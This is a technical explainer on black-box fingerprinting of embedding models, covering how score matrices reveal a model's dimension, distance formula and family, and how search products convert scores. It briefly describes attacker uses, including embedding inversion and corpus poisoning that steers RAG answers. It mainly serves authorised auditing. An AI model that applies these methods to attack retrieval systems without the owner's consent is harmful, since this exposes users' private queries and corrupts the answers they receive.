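# Black-Box Fingerprinting of Embedding Models: Inferring Dimension, Model Family and Distance Metric from Similarity Scores

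## Embedding models, similarity scores and what an outsider can see

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related meanings get nearby vectors. Search engines and question-answering tools use these models to find passages that match a query in meaning even when they share no words with it. Operators rarely tell users which model they run. Black-box fingerprinting is the attempt to identify the model by sending texts to the system and studying what it returns. Some systems return a similarity score, a number that expresses how close two texts are. From enough scores, an outsider can try to infer the formula behind the score, how many numbers each vector contains (the dimension, written *d*), and the model or at least its family.

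### From text to vector

The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through its network to produce a vector of *d* numbers. This dimension *d* is the same for a single word and for a paragraph. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) worked with thirteen open models whose dimensions range from 384 to 2560. A person can't interpret the individual numbers. Training shapes where vectors lie relative to each other, and a search system relies only on these relative positions.

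Such a system usually embeds its documents in advance and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too, compares the result with the stored vectors and returns the *k* closest documents. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives the example query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65% although it shares no words with the query, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares several and scores 28%.

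A toy model with *d* = 3 is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it gives the query "forgotten password" the vector q = (1, 2, 2), and the system holds three documents: recovery instructions with vector a = (2, 1, 2), a long security manual with b = (6, 2, 3), and a canteen menu with c = (2, −2, 1). These numbers are invented, but the formulas are the ones used in practice.

### Three ways to compare two vectors

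The dot product multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

$$q \cdot a = q_1a_1 + q_2a_2 + \dots + q_da_d$$

The dot product of the query and the recovery instructions is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. The dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so q has length √9 = 3.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths. What remains is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, a number from −1 to 1 that does not depend on how long they are:

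$$\cos(q,a) = \frac{q \cdot a}{|q|\,|a|}$$

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points, and here a smaller number means a closer match:

$$|q-a| = \sqrt{(q_1-a_1)^2 + \dots + (q_d-a_d)^2}$$

| Document | Vector | Length | Dot product with q | Cosine with q | Distance from q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, recovery instructions | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 8 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| b, security manual | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 16 | 0.76 | 5.10 |
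| c, canteen menu | (2, −2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.24 |

The three measures rank the documents in three different orders. The dot product ranks the security manual first because its vector is long. Cosine puts the recovery instructions first and the menu last, and Euclidean distance puts even the menu ahead of the manual. If all the vectors are unit-length (length exactly 1), the three measures give the same order. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* says that OpenAI's embeddings are unit-length by default.

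The number a user sees may not be any of these three. Google Cloud's Spanner database offers a cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine and therefore falls as texts get closer. Elastic's search engine reports (1 + dot product)/2 for unit-length vectors and 1/(1 + distance²) when the operator has chosen Euclidean distance. The query and recovery instructions from the earlier example score 0.89 as a plain cosine and 0.11 as a cosine distance. Elastic's Euclidean conversion gives 0.33, and its dot-product conversion gives 0.94 after both vectors are scaled to length 1.

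Scores become much more useful in bulk. A score matrix is a table with one row per query and one column per document. A second query with the vector (2, 2, −1) gives the toy system this matrix of dot products:

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 8 & 16 & 0 \\ 4 & 13 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

If the query vectors are the rows of a matrix Q and the document vectors are the rows of a matrix D, the table of scores is $S = QD^{\top}$. The important consequence for fingerprinting is that the rank of S, the number of linearly independent rows, can never exceed *d*. With *d* = 384, two thousand queries and two thousand documents produce four million scores, but these are computed from only about 1.5 million numbers, so they cannot vary freely.

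### Levels of access

Some providers sell the vectors themselves, so their customers can find the dimension by counting the numbers in a vector. Customers can also train copies of the model on pairs of texts and vectors. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2025) did this for under 300 US dollars, and their copies matched the retrieval quality of commercial models. Systems that keep their vectors private differ in how much information they reveal.

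- Scores for any chosen pair. Hugging Face's *Sentence Similarity* page documents a service of this kind. The user supplies one source sentence and a list of others, and gets back a score for each. "Machine learning is so easy" scores 0.623 against a near-paraphrase about deep learning and 0.256 against a sentence about struggling with it. An outsider with this access can fill in a score matrix cell by cell, with texts of their own choosing.
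- Scores for the top-k results. The search service that OpenAI describes returns passages with their scores, ten at most by default and up to fifty on request. Most of the score matrix stays empty, and the gaps are not random, because the low scores are the ones that never appear.
- Ordered results without scores, as on an ordinary search page.
- Unordered results. A chat tool may list the sources it drew on in no particular order.
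- Generated answers only. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes an answer from the documents that the search step has found. Where the tool hides those documents, the outsider has to guess from the answer what they were about.

Anyone who has the similarity scores can sort them to get the order of the results. An identification method that works on unordered results also works for someone who has the order or the scores for the same results, because they can ignore the extra information.

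Other parts of the system can obscure the embedding model's behavior at every level. OpenAI lets customers turn on automatic query rewriting and blend keyword matching into the ranking. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the documents found by the first. The reranker then determines the final order, and sometimes the score, so an outsider can infer much less from them about the embedding model.

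### Why anyone wants the name

An auditor wants to know whether a provider serves the model it advertises or, deliberately or not, substitutes another, such as a smaller member of the same family. Most of the writing on this problem concerns language models, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalized it for them. The auditor can usually run the advertised model elsewhere for comparison. A useful test has to catch substitutions without accusing honest providers, and keep working when a dishonest provider takes countermeasures.

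Some evidence suggests that providers do not always serve the model they advertise. *KBF* (2026) examined services that resell access to language models and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms as inconsistent with the advertised model. Most of the flagged endpoints advertised expensive models. A flag is a reason to investigate further but does not prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the provider saves money by sending only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, so most answers are unaffected.

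Embedding services have the same incentive but are less able to act on it. Vectors from two different models are not comparable, so a provider that sells raw vectors and quietly changes the model would break every index its customers had built. A search service that embeds both the documents and the queries can re-embed everything overnight, and outsiders would see only a change in the results and their scores. Partial substitution is harder for such a service because it must store a separate set of document vectors for each model.

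Attackers want the embedding model's name because other attacks depend on it. One is embedding inversion, which reconstructs a text from its vector. Raelijohn and colleagues worry about a homework-help service where pupils mention their names, ages or a relative's illness in their questions. Anyone who obtained the vectors of those questions might be able to read them. The attacker needs the vectors as well as the name, although some inversion methods use a leaked set of texts paired with their vectors instead of the name. Corpus poisoning depends more heavily on the name. The attacker plants passages in the document collection that the system will retrieve for a wide range of queries, which can steer the answers of a RAG system. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, point out that these attacks are often designed for an attacker who already knows which model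 to target. They treat fingerprinting as a way to find this out first, and conclude that an operator gains little security from hiding the model's name. Some operators also regard their choice of model as a trade secret.

### What scores leave open

An outsider cannot work out the individual numbers in a vector from similarity scores, however many they collect. Rotating every vector in the toy example by a quarter turn around the third axis changes (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). The query becomes (−2, 1, 2) and the recovery instructions become (−1, 2, 2). The first two coordinates of each vector have changed, but the dot product is still 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. The lengths, the angle and the distance are also unchanged, so all three measures give the same scores as before.

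In general a rotation or reflection is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix R, one for which $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. When R acts on queries and documents alike, it cancels out of the score matrix:

$$(QR)(DR)^{\top} = QRR^{\top}D^{\top} = QD^{\top}$$

Two sets of vectors have the same table of mutual dot products exactly when one is a rotated or reflected copy of the other, a standard result that *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) uses. A complete table of dot products, including that of each text with itself, therefore determines everything about the arrangement of the vectors except its orientation. For a model with 768 dimensions, specifying the orientation takes 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 numbers, and collecting more scores does not reduce that figure.

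That is the best case. Cosine also discards every vector's length, and Euclidean distances don't reveal the position of the whole arrangement, because they stay the same when all the vectors shift by an equal amount. A search service also normally compares queries only with documents, which leaves even more sets of vectors consistent with the scores. For example, doubling the first coordinate of the toy query and halving that of the recovery instructions gives (2, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2), and the dot product is still 8. Any invertible transformation of the queries preserves the dot products if the documents undergo the matching inverse one. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) describes the same freedom in word-embedding models that learn two separate sets of vectors. An outsider who can submit the same texts as both queries and documents gets the missing scores, and the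 freedom shrinks back to rotation if the model handles queries and documents in the same way.

So a fingerprint has to rely on quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the rank of the score matrix and its singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern in the matrix. Karasan rotated the internal vectors of language models, adjusted the weights to keep the models' behaviour the same, and then applied a popular statistical procedure for counting the significant directions in the data. In a controlled comparison, the rotation changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the singular values stayed the same. Measures built from dot products changed by less than one part in ten million.

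None of this protects a model that anyone can download. An outsider who identifies the model from its similarity scores can then use the published weights to compute the coordinates of any text's vector.

### How direct the evidence is

The two studies from 2026 that identify embedding models in search systems did so without scores. Raelijohn and colleagues used unordered results, and Garra and colleagues used rankings, unordered results and generated answers. Both could usually tell the candidate models apart. Because scores also reveal the order of results, someone with scores for the same results could do at least as well. Neither study measured how much scores would help, for example by reducing the number of queries needed or by distinguishing closely related models within a family.

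The evidence that dimension can be inferred comes from research on language models. A language model computes its output by multiplying an internal vector by a large output matrix, which gives one number for each token in its vocabulary. A table of many such outputs is again a product of two thin matrices, so its rank is no greater than the length of the internal vector. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this limit on rank to establish that two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had internal dimensions of 1024 and 2048. They could recover the output matrix only up to symmetries, and proved that for a standard transformer nobody can recover it exactly from such outputs. In parallel work, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated a dimension of about 4096 for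 OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and recommended the technique to auditors.

The same algebra applies to similarity scores, since $QD^{\top}$ has the same form. However, both teams could reconstruct an output for every token in a vocabulary, which gave them rows far longer than the dimension they were looking for. An outsider querying a search system instead has to build each row from separate comparisons, and the scores may be rounded to three decimals, as in the Hugging Face example.

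## Collecting scores and measuring their noise

To infer the embedding dimension, an outside auditor has to distinguish weak patterns in the score matrix from rounding and computation errors. The auditor therefore starts with a few hundred trial requests to learn how precise the scores are and whether they come from comparing two vectors. The auditor collects the full matrix later because doing so can be expensive.

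The auditor needs the system owner's permission for all of this, including the trial. A full matrix can take more than a million requests, which an operator could easily mistake for an attack, and some checks work best when the auditor adds documents to a shared collection. The agreement should cover the request rate, the documents the auditor may add and their removal.

### Repeating the same request

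The auditor picks about ten pairs of texts and requests each pair's score at least 20 times, at both quiet and busy hours. In *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user embedded a question and a related sentence 100 times with text-embedding-3-small, a commercial OpenAI model, and computed the cosine each time. The results ranged from 0.824468 to 0.824574, with a standard deviation of 0.000017. Three quarters of them were 0.824534, and the rest were spread over ten other values.

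Server load is a likely reason that identical requests return slightly different scores. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason language model services answer identical requests differently, and embedding models rely on the same kind of arithmetic.

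The variation can disappear if the load doesn't change. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran three embedding models five times in each of eight configurations and got identical vectors every time. Twenty identical scores collected within a minute are therefore weak evidence that a system has no noise. If the endpoint accepts a list of texts, the auditor can try to change the batch by sending a pair alone and then with 60 others.

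One text in the forum thread, the title "War Stories On The Path To Least Privilege", was much noisier. In about a quarter of attempts, two runs on it had a cosine similarity of only 0.968, and nobody in the thread found the cause. An outlier this large can spoil a whole row of a matrix. The auditor should test several texts and use the median of the repeats, which a rare outlier does not affect.

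### From decimals to a noise floor

Rounding limits precision even when repeats agree perfectly. If a system rounds to the nearest step *h*, the error lies somewhere between −*h*/2 and *h*/2, and every value in that range is about equally likely. The standard error is the square root of the average squared error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{h}\int_{-h/2}^{h/2}x^2\,dx}=\frac{h}{\sqrt{12}}\approx 0.29\,h$$

Four decimals mean *h* = 0.0001 and a standard error of about 0.00003. With three decimals it is about 0.0003.

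Counting decimals usually gives *h*, but measuring the gaps between scores is more reliable. A system that handles its scores as 16-bit floating-point numbers might return 0.82470703125. That score has eleven decimal places, but between 0.5 and 1 such numbers are spaced 1/2048, or about 0.0005, apart. Sorting a few hundred scores makes this spacing visible.

Any conversion also changes the noise. Elastic's conversion from dot product to score halves differences, so an error of 0.00003 in the score is an error of 0.00006 in the dot product. The sample code on Hugging Face's *E5-small-v2* page multiplies cosines by 100, so a score with two decimals gives the cosine to four.

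If *s* is the standard deviation of repeated scores, the noise floor combines it with the rounding error:

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{h^2}{12}+s^2}$$

With the forum user's scatter of 0.000017, a system that rounds to four decimals would have a noise floor of about 0.000033. Phillips, Toman and Estler (2008), in *Uncertainty Due to Finite Resolution Measurements*, found that this rule, which adds the squares of the two terms, works better on average than keeping only the larger term, although it is still an approximation.

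Averaging many repeats does not remove the rounding error when the scatter is smaller than half a rounding step, as Phillips and colleagues point out. Rounded to four decimals, 95 of the forum user's 100 scores would read 0.8245 and five would read 0.8246. Their average would be 0.824505, compared with 0.824532 before rounding, and thousands more calls would not close that gap.

### Errors that repeats may not reveal

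Some errors are the same every time, so they never appear in *s*. They matter when the auditor compares the system's scores with those from a local copy of a candidate model, which may run on different hardware or at a different precision. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) measures several of these errors.

| Source of error | Largest change measured | Do repeats reveal it? |
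|---|---|---|
| Batch size, 32-bit arithmetic | about 0.0000001 per coordinate | If the load varies |
| Batch size, 16-bit arithmetic | about 0.0001 per coordinate | If the load varies |
| Other texts in the batch, dynamic 8-bit arithmetic | 0.03 per coordinate | If the other texts vary |
| Documents stored with 8 bits per coordinate | vector turns by 0.56° | No |
| Documents stored by product quantization | vector turns by 40° | No |

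Dynamic 8-bit arithmetic rounds intermediate results to a coarse scale that depends on everything in the batch. A typical coordinate of a unit-length vector with 384 dimensions is about 0.05, so a change of 0.03 is large. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open model, the median cosine between the 8-bit and 32-bit vectors of the same text was 0.956. An auditor who compares such a system with a full-precision copy of the right model could easily conclude that the two models differ. Product quantization cuts each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in a codebook, which saves a lot of storage but introduces large errors.

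Milder changes of precision have less effect. Wang and colleagues found that switching the BGE model from 32-bit to standard 16-bit numbers moved its vectors by 0.000574, and switching to bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, moved them by 0.00631. If the shift has no preferred direction, it changes a dot product with another unit-length vector by roughly that distance divided by √*d*. With BGE's 768 dimensions, the change is about 0.00002 for standard 16-bit numbers and 0.0002 for bfloat16, so rounding scores to four decimals hides only the first.

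Hardware can also change the scores. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), every set of embeddings changed when the pipeline moved to a different GPU model. Eleven days later, a second machine with the same GPU model reproduced the vectors exactly. The auditor can estimate the effect by running a candidate on two kinds of hardware and comparing the scores.

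### Symmetry and self-scores

If a system embeds both texts in the same way and applies cosine, dot product or Euclidean distance, swapping the query and the document leaves the score unchanged. To test this on a search system, the auditor can take two documents from the collection, A and B, send the full text of A as a query and record B's score, then do the reverse. About 20 pairs are enough for a first look. If the two scores differ by much more than the noise floor in several pairs, the system treats queries and documents differently.

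The usual reason is that developers train many models with a prefix, a short label in front of each text. E5 models expect "query: " before a query and "passage: " before a document. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), nomic-embed-text-v1.5 uses "search_query: " and "search_document: ", while instruction-based models put a sentence describing the task before the query and nothing before the document. Google's *Embeddings* guide recommends a different template for each side when gemini-embedding-2 serves a search system. Users rarely see these prefixes because the system can add them automatically. The open-source search engine OpenSearch has supported this since version 3.5.

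An E5 system with model *f* scores A against B by comparing *f*("query: A") with *f*("passage: B"). Swapping A and B makes it compare *f*("query: B") with *f*("passage: A"). The two comparisons use four different vectors, so the two scores may differ.

Prefixes also change a text's score with itself. Without them, the two vectors are identical, so the self-score is 1 for cosine, 0 for Euclidean distance and the squared length of the vector for a dot product, which helps to tell the measures apart. With prefixes, the system compares *f*("query: A") with *f*("passage: A"), and the cosine falls below 1. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) calls the cosine distance between a text with its instruction and the same text without it "displacement". If a system adds an instruction only to queries and reports cosines, a text's self-score is one minus its displacement.

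The drop in self-score may be small. Myntti and colleagues tried 47 instructions on a set of science questions, and in seven of their eight models, the instructions that moved the query embeddings least tended to give the best search results. An operator who tunes the instruction for quality may therefore get self-scores close to 1. Short texts are best for testing because the prefix makes up more of the input.

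A symmetric result does not rule out a model designed for separate query and document prefixes, because the operator may have left them out or the service may ignore them. A user reported on Google's developer forum that vectors requested for queries and for documents were identical (*Gemini Embedding 2 Preview appears to ignore task_type*). Google's documentation now says that users of gemini-embedding-2 must write the task into the text. E5's instructions also recommend "query: " on both sides for tasks such as finding paraphrases, which makes the scores symmetric.

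Compressed storage can also lower self-scores, because the system usually compresses only the documents. If compression rotates a document's vector by 0.56°, the cosine is 0.99995, which is hard to distinguish from 1 at four decimals, while a 40° rotation lowers it to 0.77.

### When the score depends on more than two vectors

Many systems split long documents into chunks and embed each chunk separately, so a document's score may be that of its highest-scoring chunk. To check, the auditor sends excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of a long document as queries. If the system has a single vector for the whole document, these excerpts score well below 1. In *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave cosines of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.73 between full texts and their beginnings, middles and ends. An excerpt that coincides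 with a stored chunk scores close to 1, apart from the effect of any prefix.

Some systems also add titles to each passage before embedding it. *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (2026) reports that removing the titles changed the top result for 86.9% of 1,600 queries. If a passage's self-score is low and rises when the auditor puts the document's title in front of the query, the system probably adds titles.

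A hybrid search system combines the vector score with a keyword score, which depends on how often the query's words occur in a document and how rare they are elsewhere. Keyword scores have no fixed upper limit, so the system normally rescales both kinds of score before combining them. DigitalOcean's *Score Normalization Best Practices* recommends min-max rescaling for most uses. This method sets the lowest score in each response to 0 and the highest to 1. For example, vector scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 become 1, 0.5 and 0. If a fourth document with a score of 0.40 joins the list, the second document's rescaled score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although neither its text nor the query has changed.

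To test whether a score depends only on the two vectors, the auditor requests the same pair twice, adding a filter or lengthening the result list the second time so that the other results differ. If the score changes, it depends on more than the two vectors. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of many lists suggest min-max rescaling. If a shared product code or made-up word raises the score sharply, the score may include a keyword component, but this is weaker evidence because embedding models also respond to shared strings.

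A typical reranker takes the first 50 or so documents that the embedding model finds and processes each one together with the query. Raelijohn and colleagues describe this design, called a cross-encoder, which produces a relevance score directly, without computing separate vectors for the query and the document. Swapping the two texts can change the score, and a text may not be its own best match, since a question does not answer itself. Other signs of a reranker are a jump in the scores or a change of scale around the 50th result, and a response time that grows with the number of documents.

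Prefixes also cause asymmetry, so these signs may not distinguish a system with prefixes from a cross-encoder. The rank of the score matrix can help, because it is still limited to *d* with prefixes but not with a cross-encoder.

Query rewriting is harder to isolate. If a language model rephrases each query, the scores for a repeated query may jump between a few distinct values, and the self-scores of long texts may fall. If the owner is cooperating, the simplest solution is to ask them to turn off rewriting, keyword search and reranking during the test.

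### The query budget

To find the dimension, the auditor needs more queries and more documents than the vector has numbers. A matrix of 1,200 queries by 1,200 documents is large enough for the common dimensions of 384, 768 and 1,024. It has 1.44 million cells, and the number of requests needed to fill them depends almost entirely on how many scores each request returns.

| What one request returns | Requests needed | Time at ten requests per second |
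|---|---|---|
| Scores for all 1,200 documents | 1,200 | 2 minutes |
| Scores for a list of 100 texts | 14,400 | 24 minutes |
| The score of one pair | 1,440,000 | 40 hours |
| The score of one pair, symmetric system, same texts on both sides | 720,600 | 20 hours |

A search service that returns only its 50 best results does not fit in this table. After 1,200 requests the auditor has at most 60,000 scores, about 4% of the matrix, and repeating the queries does not fill the gaps. The owner may be able to offer a query that scores every document that has a vector, such as Elastic's *Dense vector query*, so that one request fills a whole row. By default, Elastic's query uses the original vectors even if the index also holds compressed ones.

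Systems can change while the auditor is collecting scores. Repeating the same 20 pairs after every 50 rows adds little work and shows whether the scores have drifted beyond the noise floor. New documents are less of a problem. When Wang and colleagues added about 2,000 documents to an index of about 8,000, roughly a fifth of the original top 50 results dropped out, but the rest kept their order. The auditor should therefore record each score by document rather than by position in the list.

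### Choosing the texts

The texts used to find the dimension should be as varied as possible. Two paraphrases give nearly identical rows, so the second adds little that can be distinguished from noise. A good collection mixes topics, lengths and languages, and includes code, lists and single words as well as prose. Short texts are safer than long ones because chunking and input limits don't affect them. E5-small-v2, for example, ignores everything after the first 512 tokens.

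To identify the model, the auditor needs a reference set of texts that stays the same for every system, candidate and later test. The auditor should store the texts exactly as sent, because even a stray space or a different kind of quotation mark can change a vector. The set can be much smaller than the one for dimension, and groups of closely related texts are worth including. Garra and colleagues expect queries about one topic, such as "George Washington" and "The first president of the US", to separate models better than unrelated queries. They reason that many models agree on the best passage for an isolated question but are more likely to differ when several passages are plausible. Their reasoning concerns lists of documents, and related texts may help less when scores are available.

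## Telling cosine, dot product and Euclidean distance apart

The auditor has to know how the system turns two vectors into a score before looking for the dimension. The search relies on the fact that a table of dot products between *d*-dimensional vectors has at most *d* linearly independent rows. Many systems apply a nonlinear function to the similarity before reporting it, and the resulting table no longer has this property.

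Suppose a model with two dimensions gives three texts unit-length vectors that point in the directions 0°, 60° and 120°. The auditor uses the three texts as both queries and documents. If the system reports cosines, the score matrix is

$$C=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.5&-0.5\\0.5&1&0.5\\-0.5&0.5&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The middle row is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2, the same as the dimension. Now suppose the system reports 1/(1 + distance²), as Elastic's search engine does for Euclidean distance. The squared distances are 0, 1 and 3, and the matrix becomes

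$$S=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.5&0.25\\0.5&1&0.5\\0.25&0.5&1\end{bmatrix}$$

No row of this matrix is a combination of the others, so its rank is 3. More texts make the problem worse. A curved formula adds squares and higher powers of the dot product, and a table of squared dot products alone can have a rank of *d*(*d* + 1)/2. For *d* = 384 that is 73,920, so a table of 1,200 texts would show no limit on the rank.

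A linear conversion changes the rank much less than a curved one. The formula (1 + cosine)/2 halves every cosine and adds 1/2 to every cell, which raises the rank by at most one. The most important thing for the auditor to know is therefore whether the conversion is curved.

### Direction and range

The auditor can start by comparing the score of two near-paraphrases with that of two unrelated texts. If the paraphrases score lower, the system reports a distance. Microsoft's *VectorDistance (NoSQL query)*, for example, describes a Euclidean score in Azure Cosmos DB that is 0 for the most similar vectors and has no upper limit. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is the cosine distance bound in the docs correct?*, the vector database Weaviate reports one minus the dot product of unit-length vectors when the operator chooses cosine, so opposite vectors get a distance of 2.

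The range of the scores narrows the options further. A clearly negative score rules out distances and most conversions, which leaves plain cosine or dot product. Elastic's *Vector similarity measures and scoring* explains that Elasticsearch can't return negative scores because its underlying search library accepts only positive ones. MongoDB likewise keeps its vector search scores between 0 and 1.

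A score well above 1 rules out plain cosine unless the system reports percentages. It usually points to a dot product, but in hybrid search it can also come from the keyword component. In *Embedding model for hybrid searches?*, a thread on the forum of the vector database Pinecone, the user winston1 reported scores of 30 or 40 for good matches, apparently with an OpenAI model. OpenAI's vectors have length 1 by default, so their dot product can't exceed 1, and nearly all of such a score would have to come from another source, such as the keyword component.

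The Euclidean distance between two unit-length vectors is at most 2, so a distance above 2, or a squared distance above 4, shows that at least one of the vectors is not unit length.

The lowest possible score is less helpful. Microsoft documents a range of 0.333 to 1 for cosine in Azure AI Search, its hosted search service, but a score of 0.333 requires two vectors that point in opposite directions, and unrelated texts rarely come close to that. In *Getting different results in vector scores?*, a thread on OpenSearch's forum, a user searched for "virus" and "dog Rex" in an index that held a passage about Ebola. The scores were 0.571 and 0.520, but the cosines, which the user computed by hand, were 0.249 and 0.076. Someone who mistook the scores for cosines could conclude that the model hardly distinguishes a relevant word from an irrelevant one.

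High scores for unrelated texts do not prove that a system converts its cosines, because some models produce high cosines for almost any pair.

### A text's score with itself

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (6, 8) point in the same direction but have lengths 5 and 10. Their dot product is 18 + 32 = 50, their cosine is 50/(5 × 10) = 1, and the Euclidean distance between them is 5.

| Measure | a with itself | b with itself | a with b |
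|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dot product | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A self-score of 1 cannot identify the measure, because cosine similarity and the dot product of unit-length vectors both give 1 for identical vectors. So do converted scores such as (1 + cosine)/2 and 1/(1 + distance²).

The auditor should therefore collect self-scores for about 20 texts of different kinds and check whether they vary. If they do, the system probably reports dot products of vectors with unequal lengths. Prefixes, chunking and compression can also make self-scores vary, but under cosine they can only lower the scores below 1.

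With a dot product, a text may score higher with another text than with itself, as a does with b. A search with a stored document's own vector can therefore return a document with a longer vector first. Elastic says that such a search returns the stored document as the top hit, which always holds for cosine and Euclidean distance, apart from exact ties.

Self-scores also let the auditor convert dot products to cosines. If *s*(a, b) is the reported score, then

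$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{s(a,b)}{\sqrt{s(a,a)\,s(b,b)}}$$

In the example, this gives 50/√(25 × 100) = 1. A result clearly above 1 for any pair means the scores are not plain dot products.

Some systems might scale only one side to length 1. Feng and Watanabe (2026) trained search models this way in *Beyond the Unit Hypersphere*, and these often found relevant documents better than versions trained with cosine. If the system scales only the query, a scores 10 as a query against b, but b scores 5 as a query against a. The self-scores are 5 for a and 10 for b. Swapping query and document therefore changes the score by exactly the ratio of the two self-scores, a pattern that a prefix would not produce across many pairs.

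An outsider who sees only the order of the results has less information. Feng and Watanabe point out that the length of the query vector scales all the scores for that query equally, so it can't change their order. Dot product and cosine can rank the documents differently only if the document vectors differ in length.

### Why unit-length vectors remove the difference

If q and a both have length 1, the denominator in the formula for cosine is 1, so the cosine equals the dot product. The squared distance is

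$$|q-a|^2=|q|^2+|a|^2-2\,q\cdot a=2-2\cos(q,a)$$

The distance falls whenever the cosine rises, so all three measures rank the documents in the same order. An auditor who sees only rankings can't tell which measure the system uses.

Even exact scores may not help. Dividing the last equation by 4 and subtracting both sides from 1 gives

$$1-\frac{|q-a|^2}{4}=\frac{1+\cos(q,a)}{2}$$

For unit-length vectors, 1 − distance²/4 and (1 + cosine)/2 give identical scores for every pair of texts. For example, a cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.40, and both scores are 0.90. More queries can't separate the two, but the auditor can treat them as the same formula because they produce the same score matrix.

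Cosine and dot product are often the same computation. According to Elastic's *Dense vector field type*, Elasticsearch scales vectors to length 1 when it indexes them for cosine and then uses the faster dot product internally. OpenSearch's *Vector spaces* describes the same approach for Faiss, a library OpenSearch can use for vector search.

### What search products report

The table converts a cosine of 0.80 between two unit-length vectors using the formulas in search products. The vectors' squared Euclidean distance is 0.40, and their Euclidean distance is 0.632.

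| Formula | Score | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| cosine | 0.80 | MongoDB's cosine operator, by default |
| 1 − cosine | 0.20 | Weaviate and Google Cloud's Spanner, cosine distance |
| (1 + cosine)/2 | 0.90 | Elasticsearch, cosine and dot product; OpenSearch, cosine; MongoDB's operator with its score option on |
| 1/(2 − cosine) | 0.833 | Azure AI Search, cosine; some older OpenSearch indexes |
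| 1/(1 + distance²) | 0.714 | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, Euclidean |
| distance² | 0.40 | Pinecone, Euclidean |
| 1 + cosine | 1.80 | Custom scoring scripts in Elasticsearch |
| 1 + dot product, or 1/(1 − dot product) when it is negative | 1.80 | Elasticsearch, maximum inner product; OpenSearch, inner product |

The formula 1/(2 − cosine) is the same as 1/(1 + cosine distance), and Microsoft publishes code that converts the score back to the cosine. The entry for Pinecone comes from a reply in narek's thread *Pinecone sometimes returns further vectors to a query first*. According to the reply, compression makes the stored vectors approximate, so the score can differ from the true squared distance. The script that adds 1 to the cosine appears in the Elastic forum thread *Cosine Similarity Script Search does not work*.

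A single score is almost never enough to identify the formula. For example, 0.714 is the cosine of two vectors in MongoDB's *$similarityCosine (expression operator)*, but in the table above it is the Euclidean score of two vectors with a cosine of 0.80. If the developer asks for a score between 0 and 1, the MongoDB operator turns the cosine of 0.714 into 0.857.

Knowing which product returned a score may not be enough to identify the formula behind it either. The OpenSearch user with the Ebola passage, whose index used the older nmslib library, got scores of 1/(2 − cosine), while OpenSearch's current documentation gives the formula as (1 + cosine)/2. Elastic's preview documentation describes an option to override the similarity measure in a single query. The measure is a setting of the index or the query, so it is weak evidence about the embedding model.

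Two of Elastic's formulas for compact vectors behave differently from the rest. When each coordinate is a whole number stored in one byte, the score is 0.5 + dot product/(32768 × *d*). A text's self-score is then usually well below 1, even without a prefix. For example, it is 0.5 + 40²/32768, or about 0.55, if a typical coordinate is about 40. When each coordinate is a single bit, the score is the share of bits on which the two vectors agree. In Elastic's example, two 40-bit vectors that differ in 18 places score 22/40 = 0.55. Every score between 40-bit vectors is a multiple of 1/40, so you can work out the dimension from the spacing of the scores.

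Developers sometimes mistake a converted score for a cosine. In *KNN _score not lining up with similarity filter*, a user set a minimum similarity of 0.85 in Elasticsearch, and the lowest-ranked result had a score of 0.925. Raising the minimum to 0.90 removed every result. Elasticsearch applies the minimum to the cosine but reports (1 + cosine)/2, so a score of 0.925 corresponds to a cosine of 0.85.

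An auditor can use the same mismatch to measure a conversion. If the system lets users set a minimum similarity, the auditor can adjust it to find the value at which a document drops out of the results. If the document's cosine lies between 0.85 and 0.90, halving that interval ten times locates it to within 0.00005. By repeating this for several documents, the auditor can plot their reported scores against their cosines and draw the conversion curve.

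### Undoing an unknown conversion

Without such a setting, the auditor can invert each plausible formula and see which one produces a low-rank matrix. In the three-text example, the reported scores were 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Assumed formula | How to undo it | 1, 0.5 and 0.25 become | Result |
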